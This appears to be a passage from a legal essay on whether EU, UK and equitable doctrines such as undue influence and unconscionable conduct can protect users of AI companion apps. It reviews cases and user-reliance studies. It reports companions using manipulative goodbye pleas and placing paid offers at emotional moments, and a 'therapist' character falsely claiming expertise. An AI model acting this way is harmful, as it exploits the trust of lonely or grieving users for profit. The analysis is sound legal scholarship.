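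Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), discusses vulnerability in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". She writes that vulnerability online depends on the situation, and that money worries, exhaustion, emotional distress or loneliness may all change how someone responds to commercial pressure. Most of these are common experiences, and a court could easily decide that an ordinary bout of loneliness is not grave enough to impair anyone's judgement.

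The new words do not require children or disabled people to prove more. Grammatically, the gravity condition applies only to "misfortune or circumstance", because "any" starts a new item in the list. A fifteen-year-old would therefore not have to show that her age has gravely impaired her judgement. Illness is less clear, because in employment cases EU law treats an illness as a disability only if it limits the person for a long time. If courts applied that definition here, someone a few weeks into a depression would have to use the new clause and prove gravity, which the UCPD does not require of people with an infirmity.

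Whether the proposed clause improves protection for people who are lonely or exhausted depends on what it is compared with. The UCPD does not list their circumstances, so a clause that covers serious cases is a gain over the old text. But the Commission's guidance is more generous than the clause, and a judge might infer that legislators deliberately included only grave circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal therefore has a point if the guidance is the baseline. However, the guidance does not bind courts, and the Haribo judgment suggests that a vulnerable group could count on little protection. Sibony and colleagues therefore have the better reading of the wording, with a reservation about short illnesses. A consumer's lawyer could also cite the Commission's statement about maintaining protection to oppose any reading that reduces it.

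A longer list of causes would not solve the other problems. The bereaved woman could satisfy the gravity condition and still lose because the plea also affected people outside her group. If the final law keeps the UCPD's identifiable-group test, Parliament and Council could probably help her more by deleting the word "only" from it than by debating how grave a misfortune has to be.

### Circumstances in UK law

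United Kingdom law already recognises that circumstances can make consumers vulnerable. Under section 247 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a group of consumers may be vulnerable because of their age, physical or mental health, or credulity, or because of "the circumstances they are in". The list begins with "among other things", so courts may add to it.

| Law | Listed causes of vulnerability | Personal circumstances |
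|---|---|---|
| UCPD, in force since 2005 | Mental or physical infirmity, age, credulity | Not listed, though the Commission's guidance includes them |
| DFA, proposed in November 2026 | Disability, age, credulity, specific misfortune or circumstance | Count if grave enough to impair judgement |
| UK Act of 2024 | Age, physical or mental health, credulity, circumstances, other causes | Count, with no stated level of gravity |

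The British test also requires that members of the group be particularly vulnerable to the specific practice causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A surgeon who has just finished a week of night shifts may be hard to fool about almost everything and still be easily persuaded by a voice that asks her to stay and talk. Her lawyer could argue that this is enough under the British wording, but under the DFA would also have to argue that a week of night shifts is a grave circumstance that impairs judgement.

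The UK still assesses vulnerability by group, however, so someone has to describe the surgeon's group and explain why its members are more susceptible than other people. An open list also gives companies less certainty than a closed one, since they cannot know which circumstances a court will add. For conversational AI, an open list still seems better, because the moods and situations that make people receptive to a chatbot are too varied for a closed one.

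### Digital vulnerability

The DFA and the UK Act both start from a consumer who is weaker than others for some personal reason. In their study for BEUC (2021), Helberger and colleagues start instead from the seller's system and use the term "digital vulnerability" for the structural disadvantage that consumers have online.

They trace this disadvantage to the seller's data, its control over the environment, and its relationship with the consumer. Over months, the user of a companion app comes to rely on the companion and tells it things nobody else knows. This relationship explains the disadvantage of the man who confided in his companion for a year better than anything in Article 5(3) does, because he may not have been vulnerable when he signed up.

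Helberger and colleagues also borrow a distinction from philosophy between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability. People are dispositionally vulnerable if circumstances could make them easy to influence, and occurrently vulnerable when they actually are. Nearly everyone is dispositionally vulnerable, because nearly everyone is sometimes tired or upset. A system that observes people continuously can learn to recognise when they are occurrently vulnerable.

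Suppose a lawyer would accept the companion's offer 1% of the time on an ordinary evening and 20% of the time on a bad one. If one evening in twenty is bad and the offers come at random, she accepts about 2% of them. If the system has learned to make offers only on bad evenings, she accepts 20% of them, although neither her character nor the wording of the offer has changed. A company could therefore find customers to exploit without looking for a vulnerable group.

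Other work broadly supports this view. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) finds that vulnerability may affect most, if not all, consumers. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that inequalities of power and information make it easier. If so, legislators cannot treat such design as the misconduct of a few bad companies.

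The claim that a system can learn anyone's weak points is less well established than the claim about incentives. It rests mainly on what companies are able to do and would gain from doing. De Freitas and colleagues showed that companion apps often send manipulative goodbyes, but not that the apps had learned which goodbye would work on which user. The lawyer's tenfold increase is invented, and a real system would often misjudge her moods. Anyone can plausibly be vulnerable to a system that learns, but how vulnerable is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies between people.

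### If everyone is vulnerable

A post on Oxford Law Blogs makes the standard objection that if anyone can be vulnerable online, the label no longer helps a court tell one claimant from another. Limited resources make this worse, because an authority that has to protect all users from everything may spend its time on mild annoyances to people who are good at complaining.

Transformative Private Law, a legal blog, adds the political objection that deciding who is vulnerable means choosing whom to protect and how, and that the concept has no agreed boundaries. A universal definition of vulnerability can hide that choice by making a decision about how much persuasion to allow look like a finding about human nature.

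The best reply uses the distinction between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability. Building codes require handrails on staircases although most people seldom need them. Anyone can slip, frail people slip more often, and the builder does not have to find out who is frail. Similarly, universal vulnerability can justify duties on system design, while a narrower category still identifies the people who need extra protection. The OECD takes this approach, proposing measures for specific groups as well as for all consumers. Oxford Law Blogs also allows for safeguards that protect some groups as categories.

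This answers the charge that digital vulnerability is an empty idea, but the idea still does not give courts a usable reference person. Under Article 5(3), a court selects a group and considers how its average member would react. If the group is everybody, its average member is the average consumer, and the bereaved woman gets no extra protection. Digital vulnerability is more useful as a reason to regulate systems that learn from their users, whoever those users are.

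The handrail comparison also has a limit, because a handrail costs little and does not bother people who never use it, while a rule protecting everyone from emotional appeals could fundamentally change AI companions, even for users who don't need the protection. A ban on asking users to stay after they have said goodbye would be closer to a handrail, because users who want to continue can keep typing.

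### What a provider has to know

Even if the law protects people in difficult circumstances, Article 5(3) of the UCPD does not require a company to find out who they are, because the foresight condition concerns an effect on a group. A company can foresee that some of its users are grieving without knowing which ones. It can change the goodbye for everyone, or at least stop placing a paid offer under it.

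A provider could use a model to estimate from each conversation whether the user was bereaved, depressed or lonely, and switch off sales messages for those users only. Although this may look like a more precise solution, it would require the company to monitor the moods of all its customers, including those who had not asked for protection.

Part of this may be unlawful without the user's explicit consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data about health and other sensitive subjects. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone can deduce from other data. An estimate that a user is depressed would therefore probably count as health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis. The GDPR does not list loneliness or grief as sensitive subjects, but a score for either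 could easily reveal something about mental health.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a privacy think tank with corporate members, warns that consumer rules based on categories such as age or health status could conflict with existing safeguards. The Digital Services Act, for example, already prohibits online platforms from using sensitive data for targeted advertising. This is a persuasive objection to requiring companies to sort customers by vulnerability, but a much weaker objection to requiring them to avoid practices that foreseeably exploit vulnerable people, since they can do that without sorting anyone.

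Detection would also be inaccurate. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are recently bereaved, and its classifier recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 18,000 bereaved people, miss 2,000, and flag 49,000 who were not bereaved, so almost three in four flags would be wrong. The company would then hold a false and intimate label on each of those 49,000 people. Nothing about the classifier would limit it to protection, and a list of lonely people is worth most to those who want to sell them companionship.

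Two articles of the DFA deal with this directly. Article 12 would ban adverts targeted by profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses special categories of data. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Under both articles, traders need not process additional personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, also recommends the "reasonable certainty" standard for adverts based on minors' data in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026).

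The assurance in Articles 12 and 13 protects privacy, but combined with a knowledge requirement it gives companies a reason not to find out whether their users are vulnerable. A provider that keeps no record of its users' troubles can charge a grieving person whatever price the profile suggests and say it was never reasonably certain that the person was vulnerable. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 does not include this wider ban. The assurance concerns advertising and pricing, so it does not settle what a provider must do about a plea like the companion's, which a court would more naturally assess under Article 5.

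A foresight test does not reward ignorance, because a company cannot escape it by choosing not to look for signs of vulnerability. It works best together with a rule about information that users volunteer. The bereaved woman may have told the companion about her husband's death, and the model has to process that sentence anyway to answer her. Using it to hold back a sales message requires no new inference and no label in a database. If the companion's memory already stores her husband's name to mention him at the right moment, the company will find it hard to argue that not mentioning the paid plan that night would have invaded her privacy.

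## The relationship of trust in equity

The man who confided in his AI companion every day for a year fits neither consumer standard well, because his susceptibility comes from his history with that companion. Equity has dealt with this kind of influence for more than two centuries under the doctrine of undue influence. The leading cases involve nuns, spouses and banks, so it is unclear whether courts would extend it to software. But the cases show how a test works when the reference person is the actual person whose decision is in dispute.

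### A gift to a convent

The idea is clearest in the Court of Appeal's *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871 and took vows of poverty and obedience. Its rules required the sisters to treat the superior's voice as the voice of God and forbade them to seek outside advice without her permission. Over the next few years, Miss Allcard gave the superior, Miss Skinner, about £7,000, which was almost everything she had. She left in 1879, and six years later she sued to recover what remained of the money.

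Miss Skinner had not lied to Miss Allcard or kept the money for herself, and the only pressure came from the vows and rules Miss Allcard had chosen to accept. The judges still held that Miss Allcard could have undone the gifts when she left, because she made them under her superior's influence and without independent advice. She lost only because two of the three judges thought she had waited too long.

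Lord Justice Lindley said that the doctrine exists to stop people from victimising others, not to save anyone from their own folly. But Miss Skinner acted honestly, so "victimising" does not describe her conduct well. Lord Justice Cotton's explanation fits the facts better. He said that the court intervenes "not on the ground that any wrongful act has in fact been committed", but as a matter of public policy, to prevent the abuse of such relationships. The Court of Appeal relied on this passage in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002, available on BAILII) when it set aside an elderly man's gift of nearly £300,000 to a neighbour who had looked after him, without finding that she had done anything sinister.

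Judges have never quite settled whether the doctrine of undue influence is about the weaker party's impaired judgement or the stronger party's misconduct. Only a year before *Hammond v Osborn*, Lord Nicholls had said in the House of Lords that undue influence means someone has misused their influence. On the first view, a tester who based an evaluation on the doctrine would measure how freely the user decided, while on the second, they would examine what the system did with the user's trust.

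### The steps of a claim

Lord Nicholls made that remark in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords decision that is the source of the modern English test. The court decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had mortgaged her share of the family home to secure the debts of her husband or his company, and later said she had signed under his undue influence.

Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all five judges supported, described two kinds of undue influence. One is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other arises when one person trusts another so much that they tend to agree to whatever that person proposes. The trusted person can then misuse the trust without any specific act of persuasion. The man in the goodbye example felt no pressure, so he would have to rely on the second kind.

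Anyone who alleges undue influence has to prove it, but when the claim rests on a relationship of trust or ascendancy, two facts are normally enough to require an answer from the other party. The claimant must have placed trust and confidence in the other party, or come under that party's ascendancy, and the transaction must call for explanation. Suppose a widower lets his niece handle all his money. A £50 birthday gift to her would not call for explanation, but if he signs his house over to her, a judge may infer that she abused his trust, even without proof of what she said to him. She will then probably lose unless she produces evidence against that inference.

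Lawyers call this a presumption of undue influence, but Lord Nicholls stressed that it is only a way of handling evidence. At the end of the trial the judge weighs all the evidence, and the claimant loses if it does not establish undue influence. The stronger party needs a better explanation the more the transaction has harmed the weaker one, so the niece would need a better explanation for the house than for a second-hand car.

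The requirement that the transaction call for explanation comes from Allcard. Lindley asked whether a gift was too large to account for by "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives". This is the only part of the doctrine that refers to ordinary people. The court considers whether ordinary motives could explain the transaction, not whether an ordinary person would have resisted the influence. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts usually needs no special explanation, because the couple may live off the business and she has good reasons to support it.

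The niece can rebut the inference by showing that her uncle made a free and informed decision. The headnote to the High Court of Australia's *Johnson v Buttress* (1936) requires proof that a gift was the "pure, voluntary, well-understood act" of the giver's mind. The transfer in that case easily failed the test. Mr Buttress, who was 67 and illiterate, had transferred his only land, which was also his livelihood, to a relative of his wife without understanding that he could not get it back.

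Independent advice is the usual evidence that someone decided freely. A solicitor can explain the document and can also give the client enough independence from the stronger party to refuse. Lord Nicholls warned that an explanation does not guarantee a free decision, since a person may fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone else's influence. Whether advice had what he called an "emancipating effect" is a question of fact in each case.

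### Relationships where the law presumes influence

The widower has to prove that he trusted his niece, but a client who gives a solicitor a large present does not have to prove this. The law presumes that solicitors have influence over their clients and does not let a solicitor argue otherwise. The same applies to parents and children, guardians and wards, trustees and beneficiaries, and doctors and patients. In each relationship, one side depends on the other and would not normally give the other a substantial gift.

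This rule establishes that the solicitor had influence over the client, but not that the solicitor abused it. The client must still point to a transaction that calls for explanation, and an agreement to pay reasonable legal fees does not qualify. Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if it treated every Christmas present from a child to a parent as suspect. Even when a transaction does call for explanation, the solicitor may show that the client acted freely.

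Marriage is not on the list, although husbands and wives often greatly influence each other, because there is nothing odd about a large gift between spouses. Engagement used to be on it. An English judge recognised a fiancé's influence in 1848, but by 1961 another judge had refused to apply the presumption because the position of women had changed so much. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the High Court of Australia also declined to presume influence between engaged couples, reasoning that people now become engaged in too wide a variety of circumstances.

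For every other relationship, the court examines the history between the parties. Banks do not normally have a relationship of trust with their customers, for example, but Lord Nicholls accepted that one might exceptionally develop. This approach suits influence that grows over time. The same two parties can fall outside the doctrine in their first week and within it a year later, and the court does not need to decide what sort of person the claimant was at the start.

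### Special disadvantage

Unconscionable conduct is a separate doctrine, and Australian courts have developed it furthest. A claimant must have been at a special disadvantage that seriously affected their ability to judge their own best interests, and the other party must have exploited it. Having less bargaining power is not enough.

The leading case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), which Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson called a landmark four decades later. *Unconscionability*, a speech by the then chief justice of the Federal Court of Australia, describes Mr and Mrs Amadio as Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English and little formal education. Their son's company had an overdraft, and the bank wanted them to guarantee it with a mortgage. According to Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*, the bank manager brought the document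 to their home and did not explain it.

The Amadios thought they were risking at most A$50,000 for six months, but the guarantee had no limit in amount or time. The bank knew that the company was in serious trouble. When the company failed and the bank demanded its money, a majority of the High Court set the transaction aside, even though the couple had no relationship of trust with the manager. The bank had taken the benefit of a guarantee from two people who plainly did not understand what they were signing.

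The disadvantage can also be emotional. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), Mr Diprose, a solicitor, was infatuated with Ms Louth, who did not return his feelings. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* describes him as emotionally dependent on her. She told him she faced eviction and would kill herself, and he bought her a house for about A$58,000. The trial judge found that she had manufactured an atmosphere of crisis about the house. When the relationship ended, Diprose asked for the house, and six of the seven High Court judges upheld an order giving it to him. Justice Toohey dissented because he thought Diprose had known perfectly well what he was doing.

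Diprose would have struggled to win under an average-consumer standard. He was an educated lawyer buying a house, so he understood the transaction better than most people could, and a reasonably circumspect buyer would have checked whether Louth was really about to lose her home. He could win in equity because the judges considered his relationship with her. The companion's plea in the goodbye example also relies on an invented need, though a month's subscription is worth much less than a house.

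A company has an important defence if it did not know of a customer's disadvantage. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a compulsive gambler who had lost more than A$20 million at a casino claimed that the casino had exploited his condition. The High Court unanimously rejected the claim. It found that he had been able to make rational decisions about whether to gamble, and that a company does not victimise a customer merely by being indifferent to his interests. The company must know of the disadvantage or deliberately avoid finding out.

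Kakavas sets a test that is harder to meet than the foresight condition for vulnerable consumers in Article 5(3) of the UCPD. It is also in some tension with Thorne v Kennedy, in which the court said four years later that it is generally enough if the stronger party "ought to have known".

### What separates the two doctrines

Thorne v Kennedy is useful because the court applied both doctrines to the same facts. Ms Thorne and Mr Kennedy (both pseudonyms) met online in 2006. She was 36, lived in the Middle East and had no substantial assets. He was a 67-year-old Australian property developer worth at least A$18 million, and he told her early on that she would have to sign a paper because his money was for his children. She moved to Australia to marry him.

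About eleven days before the wedding, Kennedy told Thorne that they were going to see solicitors and that he would not marry her unless she signed a prenuptial agreement. Her parents and sister had already flown in from Eastern Europe, and her dress was ready. Under the agreement, she would get nothing if the couple separated within three years, and a single payment of A$50,000 if they separated later without children. An independent solicitor told her not to sign, and Thorne understood the solicitor to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. Thorne signed it four days before the wedding, and in November she signed a nearly identical one, again against the solicitor's advice.

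The couple separated in 2011. The trial judge set both agreements aside, an appeal court reinstated them, and the High Court set them aside again. Five of its seven judges found undue influence from direct evidence, without needing a presumption. If the relationship had ended, Thorne would have had no job, visa, home or community, and she relied on Kennedy "for all things". The five judges said that a person can lose their free will in this sense without becoming an automaton, and that the pressure on them need not be improper.

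All seven judges agreed that Kennedy's conduct towards Thorne was unconscionable. He knew how weak her position was, had partly created it by presenting the agreement without warning, and used it to get terms that no one advising her could defend. Justice Gordon accepted this ground but rejected undue influence, because she thought Thorne had understood the agreement and made up her own mind to sign it.

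Her disagreement with the majority shows how undue influence differs from unconscionable conduct. A claim of undue influence concerns whether the decision was really the claimant's own. Unconscionable conduct can apply even if it was, provided the other party exploited a serious disadvantage to obtain it. The bereaved woman in the goodbye example could still argue unconscionable conduct if she had thought clearly about her loneliness before taking the paid plan, at least if the company knew about her loss.

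Maher and Puttick (2020), in *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, write that lawyers had generally understood advice to be an answer to many claims of this kind, and that Thorne apparently changes this, with implications for banking and commercial dealings as well as family law. In Thorne the solicitor's advice helped the claimant, because signing an agreement she knew to be terrible was some evidence that she did not feel free to refuse. This adds to the doubts about disclosure in conversational AI, since someone who reads "this companion earns money when you stay" and stays anyway may not feel free to leave.

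### Undue influence in consumer law

In EU law, the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices are the closest equivalent to these doctrines. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct and so leads them to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made, or is likely to do so. An authority that proves this does not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence.

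Undue influence here has the narrower meaning in Article 2(j), which requires pressure from a position of power, though not force. Article 9 lists what courts must consider:

- the timing, place, nature and persistence of the practice
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- whether the trader knowingly exploited a grave misfortune or circumstance
- any onerous obstacles to ending a contract or switching to another trader
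- any threat of action that the trader could not legally take.

The Court of Justice considered what counts as pressure in *Orange Polska* (2019), where customers who had arranged a telephone contract online or by phone had to sign it in front of the courier who delivered it. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, even though few people read a contract carefully while a courier waits. It could become aggressive if the courier made the customer uncomfortable, for instance by insisting on a signature or warning that any delay would mean worse terms.

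A court could find this kind of pressure in the companion's plea, especially if the companion repeats it each time the user tries to leave. It would be harder to identify the position of power the company was exploiting. One answer comes from the European Commission's 2021 guidance, which suggests that a trader who uses knowledge of someone's vulnerabilities to influence their purchases may be exercising undue influence. That might cover a companion that knows a user's secrets, but a court would still need to find pressure.

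| | Undue influence in equity | Unconscionable conduct | Aggressive practice under the UCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference person | The individual who made the gift or contract | The individual at a special disadvantage | The average consumer, or the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group |
| Is pressure necessary? | No, abuse of trust is enough | No, exploiting the disadvantage is enough | Yes, if the authority relies on undue influence |
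| Must the stronger party know of the weakness? | Not as a separate requirement | Generally yes | Only if the authority relies on a grave misfortune |
| Must someone have given in? | Yes | Yes | No, a likely effect is enough |

The bottom row of the table favours the UCPD, since a court of equity can act only after a transaction. But the UCPD has no equivalent of the inference in Etridge. Even if an authority showed that thousands of users rely on a companion for advice and that many have made purchases they can't explain, it would still have to prove pressure and its likely effect on the average consumer.

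### Predictability and scale

A test that depends on the details of one relationship is hard to apply in advance. In Thorne, the High Court quoted with approval an older judgment saying that such cases depend on a close study of the parties, including their idiosyncrasies, rather than on "legal categories susceptible of clear definition". Thorne began her case in April 2012, and the High Court decided it in November 2017. Kennedy died during the trial, and the result changed twice as three courts considered the same facts.

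Judges on the same court also disagree. In *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), decided by the High Court of Australia, an elderly farmer had sold land worth about A$700,000 to his nephew and forgiven all but A$150,000 of the price. The trial judge found no undue influence. Three of the five High Court judges found unconscionable conduct because the farmer depended emotionally on his nephew. The other two thought he had done what he wanted with his own land. Their reading is at least reasonable, since he had long meant his nephew to have it.

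The House of Lords was aware of this problem in Etridge. It could not make marriages predictable, so it gave banks a simple rule. A bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, regardless of what it knows about the marriage or how far she trusts him. It can normally do so by getting her solicitor to confirm in writing that she has received appropriate advice. Lord Nicholls refused to make banks or solicitors investigate whether a husband had put pressure on his wife, partly because the questions would outrage many wives. Companies could make a similar argument against having to screen their users for grief.

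Later judges have kept to simple rules. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) covers the English cases up to June 2025, when the UK Supreme Court decided *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*. A couple had borrowed jointly, but about a tenth of the loan paid off the man's own debts. The court held that a bank must take the usual precautions with such a loan unless the part that pays one partner's debts is trivial.

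This is a good defence of banks, but it only partly answers the criticism. The wives' lawyers argued that the solicitor's advice was often perfunctory and the whole system a charade, and Lord Nicholls conceded that no standard procedure could eliminate the risk. More importantly, the rule protects an outsider who never influenced the wife, and does not govern what the husband may say to her at home. A company whose companion talks to the user every night is arguably in the husband's position rather than the bank's, so a signed form should protect it less.

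Scale is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an app uses the trust of 100,000 people to sell each a plan at $15 a month. It takes $18 million a year, yet no single payment calls for explanation, because many people spend $15 a month on things they enjoy. Lindley said in Allcard that when a gift is small, the existence of influence is not enough, and the claimant must offer some proof that the other party used it. The 100,000 users therefore lose the inference that influence was used, which is what makes the doctrine useful, and few would go to court over $180 a year anyway.

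A court might treat a long series of payments as one transaction, which would help someone who had spent their savings on an AI companion but not the typical subscriber. Courts are also slower to find undue influence between businesses. *Undue influence*, a note by the law firm Wynn Williams on a 2022 Privy Council case, says in its title that undue influence is always more difficult to prove in commercial contexts. A sole trader who relies on a general assistant for business decisions could therefore face a harder case than someone who relies on it at home.

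These problems mostly show that individual lawsuits are a poor way to police a service with millions of users, not that the relationship of trust is a bad way to think about influence. The law already has other ways to protect people who rely on someone. The regulator of English solicitors, for example, expects a solicitor to make sure that a client who wants to leave them a significant gift first takes independent advice. This applies to every such client, including those who would never have been influenced, and nobody has to prove afterwards how much the client trusted the solicitor.

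## Whether a chatbot can stand in a relationship of trust

*The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) notes that courts have generally applied equity's doctrine of undue influence to influence between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. If the man who confided in his companion for a year wanted his money back, he would have to apply the steps from Etridge to software, which is harder than applying them to a niece or a solicitor.

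### Who the user trusts

The man trusts the companion, but his contract is with the company that runs it. Software is not a legal person, so he cannot sue the companion, and he may never have heard of the company. The company could therefore argue that he placed no trust in it, and might compare itself to the banks in Etridge.

The husbands are a better comparison, because the company chooses the companion's personality, decides what it remembers and keeps the money when the user buys something. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that an AI system can create a legal duty through its own speech and the trust it cultivates, but that the deployer, meaning the business that offers the system to users, is responsible. That seems right, because an employer who profits from a customer's trust in a salesman has little basis for objecting that the customer never trusted the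 firm.

The user is harder to help when the money goes to someone other than the agent's provider. Suppose a user relies on a shopping agent, and it persuades them to buy an expensive sofa from an unconnected shop. The shop did not influence the user and probably did not know that they relied on the agent, so a court would normally let the sale stand. The user would have to make a claim against the agent's provider, which may have earned only a commission.

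### How far users rely on chatbots

In equity, trusting a chatbot means more than believing that its answers are accurate. People rely on satellite navigation, for example, without expecting it to look after them. No study of chatbots has measured the kind of trust that Lord Nicholls described, but some come fairly close.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful study, a randomised trial. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of an open model to produce five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version about either emotional or political topics for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Each week, participants rated their reliance on the AI, which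 included wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions and acting on its advice.

The warmer versions raised reliance by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the colder ones, and emotional topics raised it by 8.6 points compared with political ones. The gap between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Participants were randomly assigned a version and a topic, so these factors caused the differences, but the effects are modest and rest on self-reports. For a lawyer, the most interesting result is that participants relied slightly more on the warmer versions without finding them more helpful, so the extra reliance was probably a response to the warmth.

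Kirk and colleagues also compared how much each participant liked the AI with how sad they felt when conversations ended. For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 11 people who discuss emotional topics with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. A person who dreads losing a companion has an obvious reason to pay for it, though this dependency does not establish that they would follow the AI's advice.

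OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran the best-known trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Emotional dependence, which covered distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

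People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it at the end of the study. This only hints that trust causes dependence, because the researchers measured trust once, also at the end, and present the finding as a hypothesis for later work. Dependence may equally have led people to trust the chatbot. Heavier users were also lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how long to chat, so heavier use may not be the cause. The study also had no group that used no chatbot, so it can't show the overall effect of four weeks of ChatGPT use.

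Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics ended up less dependent than people who chose their own. This seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding of higher reliance after emotional conversations. The two trials used different scales and comparison groups, so both results may be correct. But a legislator would have only weak evidence for assuming that intimate subjects create dependence and practical ones do not.

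In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later, an interval closer to the man's situation than four weeks. Those who had used it most intensively at the start disclosed more to it a year later, even after controlling for their initial disclosure. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. However, the study was observational, so isolation may have led people to use the app, and almost two thirds of the original participants did not return. The survey also did not ask whether users followed a character's advice. Disclosure suggests trust but does not establish it, since people also confide in diaries.

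Shorter studies give some support to the idea that trust grows with use. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites interviews with users of Replika, a companion app, who came to trust it more and tell it more about themselves over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. If this holds over longer periods, a company could not prevent a relationship of trust just by switching off the companion's memory.

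Trusting an adviser is different from doing what it recommends. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbot more trustworthy and more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. This result from one conversation about a donation cannot rule out that a chatbot influences someone who has confided in it for a year. But it does mean that a claimant who proves trust has not yet proved influence, and that a high trust score in an evaluation should not count as evidence of manipulation.

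Some evidence also suggests that companions are not especially habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

All these studies concern users, but SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic that worked with BEUC, examined what the products do to win trust. Between December 2025 and January 2026, its testers talked with three apps for about half an hour at a time, over a total of six weeks. They played a man looking for a girlfriend on Replika, a woman seeking advice about mental health and a violent relationship on Character.AI, and a girl under 18 on Snapchat's My AI.

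Replika turned the conversation towards romance even though the testers had left it in "friend" mode, and invitations to subscribe appeared when the exchange became emotional or sexual. The company placed these offers there, and the user's feelings for the character make them attractive, even though the character seemed unaware of them and the company might therefore say that the character never sold anything. On Character.AI, a "therapist" character claimed professional expertise, promised confidentiality and presented itself as an adequate source of support. My AI refused romance, pointed the girl to trusted adults and did not push its paid version.

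The tests by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique used one invented person per app and no fixed script, and the clinic warns that results may vary with the version and language. The tests cannot establish how often this behavior occurs or whether a real user would have subscribed, but they show that two of the three products encouraged the kind of reliance that matters in equity. This evidence may be as useful as an average from an experiment to a court deciding whether a relationship of trust existed, because the court also has the claimant's chat history.

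### What the user gives

A user can give a companion chatbot money, personal data and time. The doctrine of undue influence is best suited to money, at least when the sum is larger than a monthly fee. Replika sells in-app currencies that pay for clothes and personality traits, and a lonely user who spent half his savings on them could argue that ordinary motives do not account for the spending. The company would reply that people spend as much on hobbies such as golf. A court would probably consider whether he made the purchases in response to requests from the chatbot.

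Data is harder to fit in. Browning (2026), a retired Texas judge, observes that companions need extensive personal data to work, including users' preferences, behaviour and shared images. A man who tells a companion things he has told nobody else has given up something valuable, but he did so for an ordinary reason, to have a better conversation. It is also unclear what a court could give back. It could order the company to delete the conversations, but the company might already have trained a model on them.

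The doctrine does not cover a user's time or opinions. Staying up for another half hour is neither a gift nor a contract, so a court has nothing to set aside. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* describes a scenario in which a companion gradually reinforces one political stance until the user's views become more intolerant. Equity would have no transaction to examine there either, however completely the user trusted the companion. Many evaluations of manipulation measure changes in belief, so a tester who borrowed the whole doctrine would have to ignore much of what evaluations are for. The sensible course is to borrow the reference person, someone with a history of relying on the system, and drop the requirement of a transaction.

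### Influence without intent

Software has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but on Lord Justice Cotton's view in Allcard, the man's case does not depend on what the companion meant to do. Lord Nicholls's stricter view requires misuse of influence, but a court could find this in the company's conduct, such as its decision to place a paid offer below a plea it knew to be effective.

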